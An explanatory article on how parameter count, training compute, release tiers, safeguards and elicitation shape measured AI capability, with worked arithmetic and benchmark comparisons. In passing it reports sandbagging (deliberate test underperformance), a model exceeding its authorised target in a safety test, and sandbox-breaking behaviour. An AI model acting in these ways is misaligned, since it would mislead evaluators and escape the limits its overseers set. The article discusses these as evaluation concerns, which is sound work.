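# Model size, release tier and elicitation: what they tell us about an AI system's capabilities

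## What do model size, release tier and elicitation mean?

People use an AI model's size, the computation that went into training it and its place in the developer's product range as rough guides to how capable it is. They usually check those guides against test scores, which depend on how the tester runs the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from September 2026. GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's flagship model, and ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. With reasoning effort at its maximum, the same model scored 62.7% when the testing software carried forward only the notes Astra wrote for itself, and 98.6% when the software preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

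### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model is a large mathematical function. Training sets the values of its adjustable numbers, called parameters. A model's nominal size is its number of parameters, so a "70B" model has 70 billion. The model's input and output are made up of tokens, short chunks of text that are often a word or part of one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again.

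A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. Such a model therefore has both a total parameter count and a smaller active count, which is the number of parameters used for any one token. For example, a hypothetical model with 700 billion total parameters and 70 billion active ones needs enough memory to hold all 700 billion, but it does roughly as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 70 billion parameters.

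Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). A standard approximation needs two inputs:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the 6 by counting operations in the matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation. In the forward pass, where the model computes its prediction, each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 operations. The backward pass works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. It requires two matrix multiplications of the same size, one to find the changes to the parameters and one to pass the error signal back to earlier layers, which adds 4 operations per parameter for each token.

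For a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a little under two-thirds of the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The formula also reproduces an example from the Commission's guidelines, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, of a model with 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion training tokens and 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

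Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI training runs, includes two adjustments to training compute that matter in practice. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active experts count, and if the developer trains on the same data several times, each pass counts.

Models of different sizes can use the same amount of training compute. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 150 trillion tokens would use the same 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP as the 70-billion-parameter model above. Running a model takes further computation, called inference compute. This involves only the forward pass, which takes 2 operations per active parameter per token. The 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and an answer with ten times as many tokens takes roughly ten times the computation. Whoever runs the model can choose how much inference compute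 to use, whereas training compute is fixed once training ends.

### Four objects under one name

A name such as "GPT-4" can refer to any of four objects, and a test score usually belongs to only one of them.

1. The weights, meaning the parameter values that pretraining (the long first stage of training, on very large amounts of text) leaves behind. A model in this state continues text and follows instructions poorly.
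2. The post-trained model. The developer trains the weights further, on demonstrations and rewards, so that the model answers questions, follows instructions and calls tools. This alters the values of the parameters and normally leaves their number alone.
3. The post-trained model with its settings and safeguards: the reasoning effort, the limits on length, the developer's standing instructions, and the filters that block some requests.
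4. The whole system, in which a scaffold (software around the model) calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and manages its memory.

Systems built on models of the same size can differ widely in capability. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, system administration, web research and similar work. The pretrained model, in a simple scaffold, succeeded on 5% of the tasks. That figure is probably too low, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for this model. OpenAI's post-trained version of June 2023 reached 30% with the same scaffold. Adding more tools and a second model to rank its possible actions raised this to 38%, though that increase was within the statistical noise. None of these changes involved a larger GPT-4, so a reader could not have told the 5% system from the 30% one by parameter count alone.

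Settings and safeguards are easier to overlook because users rarely see them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in one safety test "without production safeguards". Testing without those safeguards is right for some purposes, but customers use the model with them in place. Reasoning effort matters enough that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots a single model as several connected points, one for each level.

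There is no settled term for the fourth object. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves "scaffold" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory that the model works from, and "harness" for the program that calls the model and carries out its tool calls. Many developers use "harness" for all of it. The broad sense is more useful for reading test results, and "scaffold" can also have that meaning. An "evaluation harness" is easily confused with these, but it is the software that hands out the tasks and grades the answers, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. The same guide notes that anyone who tests an "agent" tests the model and its scaffold together.

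### Release tiers

A release tier is the product class that a developer gives a model. Developers commonly sell a family of models in small, middle and flagship versions, and some also offer one version to approved organisations and another to everyone. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that test language models, gives pairs of lower and higher tiers from earlier generations: GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It defines "tier lag" as testing the lower model of such a pair when the stronger model, released within 90 days of it, was already available.

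Price is the part of a tier that outsiders can observe directly. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The software developer Simon Willison took it to be OpenAI's competitor to Fable. Equal prices put two models in the same market class, but they are weak evidence about parameter counts because price also reflects demand, margins and the efficiency of the developer's hardware.

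### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its best performance on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes it as unlocking or enhancing a model's latent abilities after training. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two reasons safety testers do this. They may want to know what a determined person could get out of the model, in which case a team of testers stands in for that person. Or they may worry that the model itself could perform better in real use than in the test, because something in real use brings out behaviour that the test did not.

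The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance recorded in a test and what the same model reaches with better elicitation. Nobody can measure it in full, because they can only compare against the best method tried so far. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. In the worked example above, that would make a 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP model perform like one trained with roughly 3 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The conversion is crude and the gain differs a great deal between tasks, but even half that effect is too large to leave out of a capability estimate, which is a claim about what a system can do, inferred from test results under a stated protocol.

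The main kinds of elicitation run roughly from cheap to expensive:

1. A different prompt. The tester rewords the question, adds worked examples or asks for a plan first. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares models across paraphrases and finds questions that a model gets wrong as originally worded and right in at least one other wording. The gap is widest for models of middling accuracy. Some of it may be luck, since more wordings also mean more chances to guess correctly.
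2. More reasoning effort. Many current models have a setting that governs how many tokens they produce as working before they answer. The cost is time and tokens.
3. Repeated attempts. Testers write pass@k for the probability of at least one success in k attempts. A model that succeeds 75% of the time on a single attempt gets at least one success in three about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³), and succeeds all three times only about 42% of the time (0.75³). The first number is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.
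4. Tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access. Somebody has to connect them, and usually to isolate them so that the model can do no damage.
5. A better scaffold. This takes engineering time as well as tokens. The most elaborate one in the GPT-4 experiment generated eight possible actions at every step and ranked them with a model that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings. Effort in this direction can also backfire: two off-the-shelf scaffolds did noticeably worse than the evaluators' own simplest one, with the same GPT-4 inside.
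6. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples or rewards. It requires training data, computing hardware and access either to the weights or to a developer's fine-tuning service. It also changes the parameters, so the model that comes out is no longer strictly the one that went in.

The order is loose. A thousand repeated attempts at a long task can easily cost more than connecting a Python interpreter.

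### What successes and failures show

The elicitation choices above, the grading rule and the token budget (how many tokens the model may read and write before the software stops it) make up a test's protocol. Every score depends on the protocol, even a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled human needs. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need ten minutes or a day. Testers need human timings to place tasks on this scale, so the METR task suite rates each task by how long a person with the relevant expertise would take. The same model may have a longer time horizon with a better scaffold or a larger token budget.

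A success is stronger evidence about a system's capabilities than a failure. A system can do a task if at least one workable protocol leads to success, so one sound success with such a protocol is enough to show that it can. Showing that it cannot would require ruling out every workable protocol, and a failure rules out only the one the tester used. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore treat a capability claim that omits the elicitation as a claim about a test configuration.

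Many failures have mundane causes. The model may have run out of tokens while it still had approaches to try. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares this to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. The task itself may also be broken, which Anthropic says is the usual cause when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts. It gives the example of a grader that expects a script in a file location that the instructions never gave. Redwood Research lists more concerning reasons why a model might underperform on a sound task: an aversion to dangerous tasks that emerges even though the developer trained the model only to be helpful, a habit of imitating how a human would respond, or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test.

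Successes need checking too. One correct answer in many attempts may be a fluke, so McFadyen and colleagues count a model as able to do a task only if it succeeds in at least two independent runs. The METR guidelines on elicitation warn that testers who correct for spurious failures can overstate a model's ability if they also excuse genuine ones. A success with a code interpreter reflects the combined ability of the model and the interpreter.

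Failures are still useful evidence. They become stronger evidence when testers vary the protocol and the result doesn't change, provided the testers vary more than one kind of elicitation. For example, when McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on HealthBench, a medical test, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points on average. That result alone would suggest that the models were close to their limit, but in the same experiments the share of runs above a pass mark was 14 percentage points higher when judged by a model's best submission instead of its first. Models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a user who couldn't tell which submission was best would see less of that gain.

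## What does the number of parameters limit?

The case for ranking models by size rests on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Kaplan and colleagues published an influential version in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues followed with another in 2022. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, use a formula of the same general kind:

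loss = a / Nᵅ + b / Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, α and β are fitted constants. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 25% gives 1.39.

More parameters and more data both reduce the loss, with diminishing returns. If α were 0.3, for example, ten times as many parameters would halve the first term and leave the second unchanged. A large model trained on little text can therefore have a higher loss than a small model trained on a lot. Even if the scaling laws hold, we can reliably rank two models by parameter count only when their training data are similar.

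The laws also predict only loss, and predicting success on a given task takes another step. Xiao and colleagues trained six reference models with between 5 million and 800 million parameters. These were enough to fit the loss curve, but most models of this kind score no better than guessing on real tests. To connect loss with test scores, the team added larger models from other developers and fitted a second, S-shaped curve. On this curve, the same reduction in loss can add almost nothing to a weak model's score and a great deal to a middling one's. A task with ten steps shows why. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole task 35% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 90% of the time.

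Within one model family, larger models usually score higher. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on seven tests for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 397 billion. The larger version scores higher on all seven, including 81 to 49 on olympiad-style mathematics and 84 to 62 on a programming test. A developer tends to use similar data and methods across a family, so size is one of the main differences between its models.

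Parameter count is a much less reliable guide to which model performs better when the models come from different families. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, compared two small language models from different developers on a test of logical inference in 15 African languages. The model with 560 million parameters got 52.3% right and the one with 278 million got 54.5%, a difference within the statistical noise. The better model varied by language, with gaps of up to 22 points.

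### Stored facts

A model can work out some answers, but it must have others stored in its parameters unless it can look them up with a search tool. For example, it can't deduce the year a particular museum opened from other facts.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the cost of storing a founding year at about 9 bits, because nine yes-or-no choices are enough to pick one year out of roughly 500. Li also cites two estimates of how much a parameter can hold. One is about 2 bits, from experiments with synthetic facts, and the other is about 3.6 bits, from later work on memorisation in GPT-style models. The arithmetic for a small and a very large model is as follows:

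| | 3 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at 2 bits each | 6 billion bits (0.75 GB) | 2 trillion bits (250 GB) |
| Capacity at 3.6 bits each | 10.8 billion bits (1.35 GB) | 3.6 trillion bits (450 GB) |
| Number of 9-bit facts | 0.7 to 1.2 billion | 220 to 400 billion |

No real model reaches these ceilings. The same parameters also have to hold vocabulary, grammar, methods for solving problems, and the links between facts, such as which museum a founding year belongs to. Li cites another estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes through the data.

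Which facts a model stores depends largely on how often its training text states them. For the most prominent institutions and places in Li's data, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%, probably because text about a famous bridge, for example, often repeats its name but rarely mentions when it opened. Larger models retain more of the facts that appear only a few times.

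Li's test measures this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers, from common knowledge to very obscure facts. Some questions ask when an institution was founded, and others ask for a computer scientist's field and one of their works. Li ran six reference models of increasing size and assigned each question to a tier based on the size at which the models began to answer it correctly. The final version leaves out 89 ambiguous questions. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910).

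For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted scores better than the active count, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts, including those inactive for a given token. Turning on a model's reasoning mode added 2.3 points on average but nothing on the most obscure tier. Reasoning seems to help a model retrieve facts it has stored, but it can't supply facts the model never stored.

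Li also uses the relationship in reverse, to make rough estimates of the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. The 90% prediction band spans a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, so the estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 has a band from 1.5 to 15 trillion. The method put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its true size. It can also underestimate a model that declines to answer questions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for the older model.

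The 0.910 warrants some caution. Li dropped about 15% of the questions because a smaller reference model answered them correctly and a larger one didn't. This was meant to remove ambiguous questions, but it also favours questions on which size matters. Sturb and LawrenceC's *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) pointed out that the size estimates in an earlier version changed a good deal with the penalty for wrong answers. Li removed the penalty in response. In the revised paper, adding one back barely changes the overall fit, but it still moves estimates for individual developers' models by a factor of two or three. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Li didn't write, gives the general relationship some outside support. Its scores track size almost as closely, with an R² of 0.904, though on only ten models.

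### The Densing Law

On many other tests, the number of parameters needed for a given score has fallen quickly. Xiao and colleagues measure this with "capability density", which is the estimated number of parameters a reference model would need to match a model's test scores, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 4.

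Sun Maosong's team at Tsinghua University found, using 29 models, that the highest density among open models doubled about every 3.3 months. The university's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives a later estimate of 3.5 months, based on 51 models from February 2023 to April 2025. At that rate, the size needed for a fixed score falls about elevenfold in a year. One of the team's examples is MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, which matched or exceeded Mistral-7B from the previous September with about a third of the parameters.

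The trend describes the best open model at each date, so a typical new model may be well below it. The trend also depends on the choice of tests and reference models, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. The original five tests cover general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming.

Tsinghua University attributes higher density to better model designs, training algorithms and data. Longer training also raises it, because the calculation assumes a reference model trained on one trillion tokens. A developer who trains a small model on fifteen trillion tokens gets a higher density partly by using more computation on each parameter. Leaked test questions would also raise the measured density of a model that had memorised the answers.

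Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", which lets the student learn from worked solutions that it could not have produced itself. This is a common way to make a good small model. But when Xiao and colleagues compared some distilled and pruned models with their originals, the smaller models took less compute to run but usually had lower density, meaning less capability per parameter.

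Post-training is mostly a separate source of improvement. The Densing Law figures come from pretrained models, so the trend doesn't include the gains from teaching a model to reason through problems.

Li tested whether the same trend holds for stored facts, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. In Li's fit, doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 points, so if density doubled every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size should gain about 1.29 points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

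This is good evidence against the Densing Law rate for facts, but it doesn't rule out some progress. The confidence interval reaches 0.33 points a month. At that pace, better training would make up for halving a model's size in a little under 14 months.

Other tests do show the faster trend. At a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 points a month, while SimpleQA scores rose by only 0.03 points. The two findings are compatible if training has become better at fitting methods, but not facts, into a model of a given size. Distillation probably doesn't get around the storage limit either. According to a comment on the Sturb and LawrenceC post, a student model has no more room for facts than any other model of its size.

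### VibeThinker-3B

VibeThinker-3B, which the Chinese company Sina Weibo released in June 2026, is a good test of how far training can make up for small size. Xu and colleagues built it entirely by post-training an existing Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B.

They first had larger teacher models write several solutions to each problem, then trained the small model on the solutions that passed checks, such as having the right final answer or running correctly. Next they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They gave most weight to problems the model solved about half the time, because a model learns little from problems it always gets right or always gets wrong. They did this for mathematics, then programming, then science. Finally, they trained a single model on good solutions from all three stages and added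 training on following instructions.

The scores below come from their report. AIME26 is the 2026 edition of an American school mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench and OJBench test programming.

| Model | Total parameters | AIME26 | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 41.0 | 29.1 | 5.2 | 41.7 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
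| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |

SmolLM3 and VibeThinker-3B have the same nominal size, but their AIME26 scores differ by 53 points. VibeThinker-3B matches models about 220 and 330 times larger on that test. This is evidence, with several qualifications, that the number of parameters does not strictly limit performance in competition mathematics.

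All the strong models score close to the maximum on AIME26, which hides differences between them. On IMO-AnswerBench, a harder set of 400 olympiad-level problems, VibeThinker-3B scored 76.4, against 78.3 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 81.8 for Kimi K2.5. It also scored 10 to 16 points below them on OJBench, so it is level with them on only one of the two programming tests. The VibeThinker team took many of the other models' scores from published reports and leaderboards, which may have used different testing protocols.

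Comparing total parameters also exaggerates the difference in computation. The largest Qwen3.5 model has 397 billion parameters, about 132 times as many as VibeThinker-3B, but it uses only 17 billion for each token, less than 6 times as many as VibeThinker-3B.

Xu and colleagues think that reasoning can fit into a compact model while broad knowledge needs many parameters, and they cite VibeThinker-3B's lower GPQA Diamond score as support. Li's results on stored facts make this plausible, but GPQA Diamond is weak evidence for it. Qwen3.5-4B, which is only slightly larger, scored 6 points higher than VibeThinker-3B. Phi4-Reasoning-Plus, with 14 billion parameters, scored 81.9, about the same as DeepSeek V3.2. Some of VibeThinker-3B's shortfall must therefore come from its training, which concentrated on mathematics and code. A test of obscure facts would better separate the effect of size from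 that of training.

The other worry is contamination, where a model does well because its training data included the test questions. The team removed training examples that shared strings of words with the tests. This catches copies but can miss reworded questions, and the team rewrote existing problems when creating training data. The filter also can't remove anything the teacher models had already learned from the tests.

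As a stronger check, the team used problems from eight LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. VibeThinker-3B passed 123 of 128 submissions (96.1%), one more than GPT-5.2. The submissions were four attempts at each of 32 problems, though The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* describes them as 128 problems. Repeated attempts at the same problem give less information than attempts at new ones, so the effective sample is smaller than 128.

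The check works only if training ended before the contests began, and The Decoder reports that it did. Xu and colleagues call the contests unseen in a report dated two weeks after the last contest. If that is right, memorised answers can't explain the result. The result is still narrow, because new contest problems resemble old ones in form and the model had trained on many problems of that kind. The ranking on this test also doesn't match general ability very well. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.7%, and GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, scored 76.6%.

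### Small models on broader tests

A program can check the answers to competition problems, which makes the problems well suited to reinforcement learning. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index covers a wider range of tasks by combining several evaluations into one score.

Inkling Small, from the American AI company Thinking Machines, has 276 billion parameters, less than a third as many as the company's original Inkling, but scores 40 on the index against Inkling's 41. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that the smaller model is slightly ahead on GPQA Diamond, by 89% to 87%, but behind on factual knowledge and on agent tasks, which involve work over many steps. The deficit in factual knowledge would be expected from Li's results. The reason for the deficit on agent tasks is less clear, and one pair of models isn't enough evidence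 to establish it.

A newer small model can beat one twice its size. MiniCPM5-15B, which uses 2.8 billion of its 15 billion parameters per token, scores 11 on the index, while Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B scores 6. These figures come from Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026), which is useful outside evidence because the organisations behind MiniCPM also proposed the Densing Law.

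But 11 is still a low score. A model with 36 billion parameters scores 14 in the same article, and both are far below Inkling Small's 40. The comparison with Inkling Small is approximate, since the scores were published at different times and the index may have changed in between, but the gap is much too large to dismiss. Small models can match very large ones on selected skills, but they remain far behind when a test covers many skills.

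MiniCPM5-15B also did relatively well on Artificial Analysis' knowledge test, scoring −2 against −6 for Qwen3.8 27B. The test subtracts points for invented answers, so a model can score higher without storing more facts if it declines to answer when it doesn't know.

### What one pass can compute

Size is also related, though less directly, to the number of steps a model can take before it answers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer handles all the tokens in parallel but needs the results of the layer below. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can perform in one forward pass, and this limit is the same for easy and hard questions.

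Adding parameters raises this limit only slowly, because developers make models wider as well as deeper. The largest of Xiao and colleagues' six reference models has about 158 times as many parameters as the smallest, but only 4.5 times as many layers (36 versus 8).

Suppose a model is given a list of swaps between three cups and has to say which cup a ball ends up under. The effect of each swap depends on where the ball is at that point. Theoretical work on closely related problems indicates that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't handle lists of every length in a single pass. It can do much more if it writes down intermediate steps. Once the model has written "the ball is under cup 2", that text becomes part of its input, and the next pass can start from there. The number of steps it can carry out then grows with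 the length of its answer.

This helps explain how a 3-billion-parameter model can solve olympiad problems. Xu and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B to write long chains of reasoning, up to about 64,000 tokens. A small model that writes thousands of tokens can perform many more steps in sequence than a large model that answers immediately.

Written steps help with some tasks but not others. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many items there were. For each model, they found the length beyond which it usually got the count wrong. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. In 77 models that could run with reasoning on or off, turning it on used 224 times as many tokens in the median case and left the median counting limit unchanged. On an object-tracking task, reasoning extended the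 limit severalfold.

Dai and Fan's explanation is that a written note helps only if the model can tell which point in the text the note refers to. "The ball is under cup 2 after the fifth swap" refers to a clear place in the list, but "Forty so far" doesn't when every item looks the same. Larger models tended to count further, but size didn't fully account for the differences. Dai and Fan leave open whether counting predicts performance on long practical tasks.

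A network can also take more steps by using the same layers repeatedly. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published in 2025, has about 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises a draft answer with the same two-layer network. It solved about 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of those in ARC-AGI-2, two earlier sets of visual puzzles from ARC Prize. At the time, some general-purpose language models with tens of thousands of times as many parameters scored lower.

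The comparison is limited because this network learned only to solve grid puzzles, and can't read a question or write a sentence. But it does show that a hard reasoning task doesn't necessarily require many parameters, if the network can specialise and reuse its parameters many times.

### How tight the limits are

The number of parameters limits recall of obscure facts the most. According to Li's fit, a model with 3 billion parameters would score about 40 points lower on questions about such facts than one with a trillion, and almost three years of better training haven't measurably narrowed that gap. A parameter count is useful evidence of how well a model will answer such questions, provided that it has no search tool and doesn't refuse them.

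Size predicts scores less well on tests that mix knowledge with reasoning. In Li's comparison, it accounts for about 70% of the variation between open models on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 52% on GPQA Diamond. The same is probably true of broad indexes and agent tasks. Larger models have a clear advantage on them, but a newer or better-trained model can overcome a large difference in size.

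For competition mathematics and short programming problems, size has little measurable effect between about 3 billion and a trillion parameters if the developer has invested heavily in post-training. There must be some size below which post-training can't compensate, but it is hard to say what that size is. VibeThinker-3B's predecessor, which had 1.5 billion parameters and cost less than $8,000 to develop according to *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025), scored higher than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 on AIME 2025.

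## What does a product name or release tier say about ability?

Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so customers usually choose by name, price and the developer's description. The table below shows the higher-tier models in three line-ups at the end of November 2026. The descriptions come from TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, and some of the prices come from Newsbricks' *Google Debuts Gemini 4 Neon*.

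| Developer | Model | Recommended use | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Ambitious, open-ended technical work | $8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Everyday work | $4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | The hardest projects | $8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | Everyday work | $2 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | The hardest, longest projects | $4 (from 1 December) |
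| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | Complex tasks that come up often | $3 |

These tiers mostly sort models by how much time and money a job justifies. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday tasks even though Fable 5.2 beat it on nearly every test the company ran. Google presents Neon as faster than Carbon and, at its default setting, 32% cheaper per task.

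Prices also change for reasons unrelated to ability. Until 30 November, Google sold Carbon at a promotional $2 per million input tokens, less than it charged for Neon, the tier below. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra each cost 20% less per token than the weaker models they replaced.

The price per token also doesn't determine how much a task costs. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have the same input and output prices, but OpenAI reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of Fable's cost. If the cost figure is right, the difference in cost must come from how many tokens each model uses and how much of its input gets the discount on reused text.

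### One model under two names

A tier can also mark who may use a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the two have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted.

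Fable's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags anything that looks related to hacking. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block a flagged conversation. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked request instead.

The safeguards activated so consistently on the cybersecurity tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore published cybersecurity scores only for Mythos 5.1, with safeguards off. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code, and awards up to 16 points per flaw for progress towards using it to take control. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80, and iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* gives Opus 4.8's score as 5.56. Someone who ran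 ExploitBench on Fable 5.1 would probably get a score near 5.56 and could easily conclude that the model was half as capable as it is.

A refusal by the public version is therefore no evidence that the weights lack an ability. The safeguards may even suggest that the ability is there, because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin after the model became better at hacking. But the refusal of any particular request is only weak evidence of this, because the filters also block harmless requests.

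Testers can't see some safeguards. iTnews reported that Fable 5, the previous version, had a safeguard that made the model less useful to anyone who seemed to be building a competing frontier model, without notifying the user or switching to another model. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on AI development could have recorded a failure with no sign that the safeguard had caused it.

A developer can also train a model to refuse, and removing the filters doesn't remove those refusals. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra had weaker filters than GPT-6 Astra, but that the model itself refused tasks that GPT-6 Astra's filters had blocked. This is one reason developers also test versions without trained refusals.

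Safeguards lower overall scores more on some tests than on others. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index, the fallback models wrote only about 4% of the output tokens. The effect is probably larger on GDPx, a set of 206 difficult professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, because safeguards sometimes interfere with tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which are three of its 11 domains. Gemini 4 Neon came first in biology, and Kan and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse more of the tasks.

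They also publish a second ranking that leaves out those three domains. The first ranking is more useful to a customer who needs help with biology, because it reflects the product as sold. The second is closer to what the weights can do, although it also gives partial credit in law and finance, so the differences between the rankings don't come from safeguards alone.

The two names are also less strictly separated than they appear. Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, runs on Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that any Claude Enterprise customer can use Claude Security, including those outside Anthropic's vetting programme for cybersecurity.

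### When a lower tier overtakes a higher one

In September 2026, two of Anthropic's lower tiers overtook its highest one on the Artificial Analysis index. The index changed during the month, so it is important to compare scores from similar versions. These four models scored 12 to 14 points lower after the change, although the models themselves were the same:

| Model | Index on 1 September | Index version 4.3 |
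|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place at 53 on version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Later that month, Opus 5.5 scored 58 on version 4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. Sonnet 5.5, from the tier below Opus, scored 56, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). By this measure, Anthropic's most expensive model, Fable, was not its most capable until Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November.

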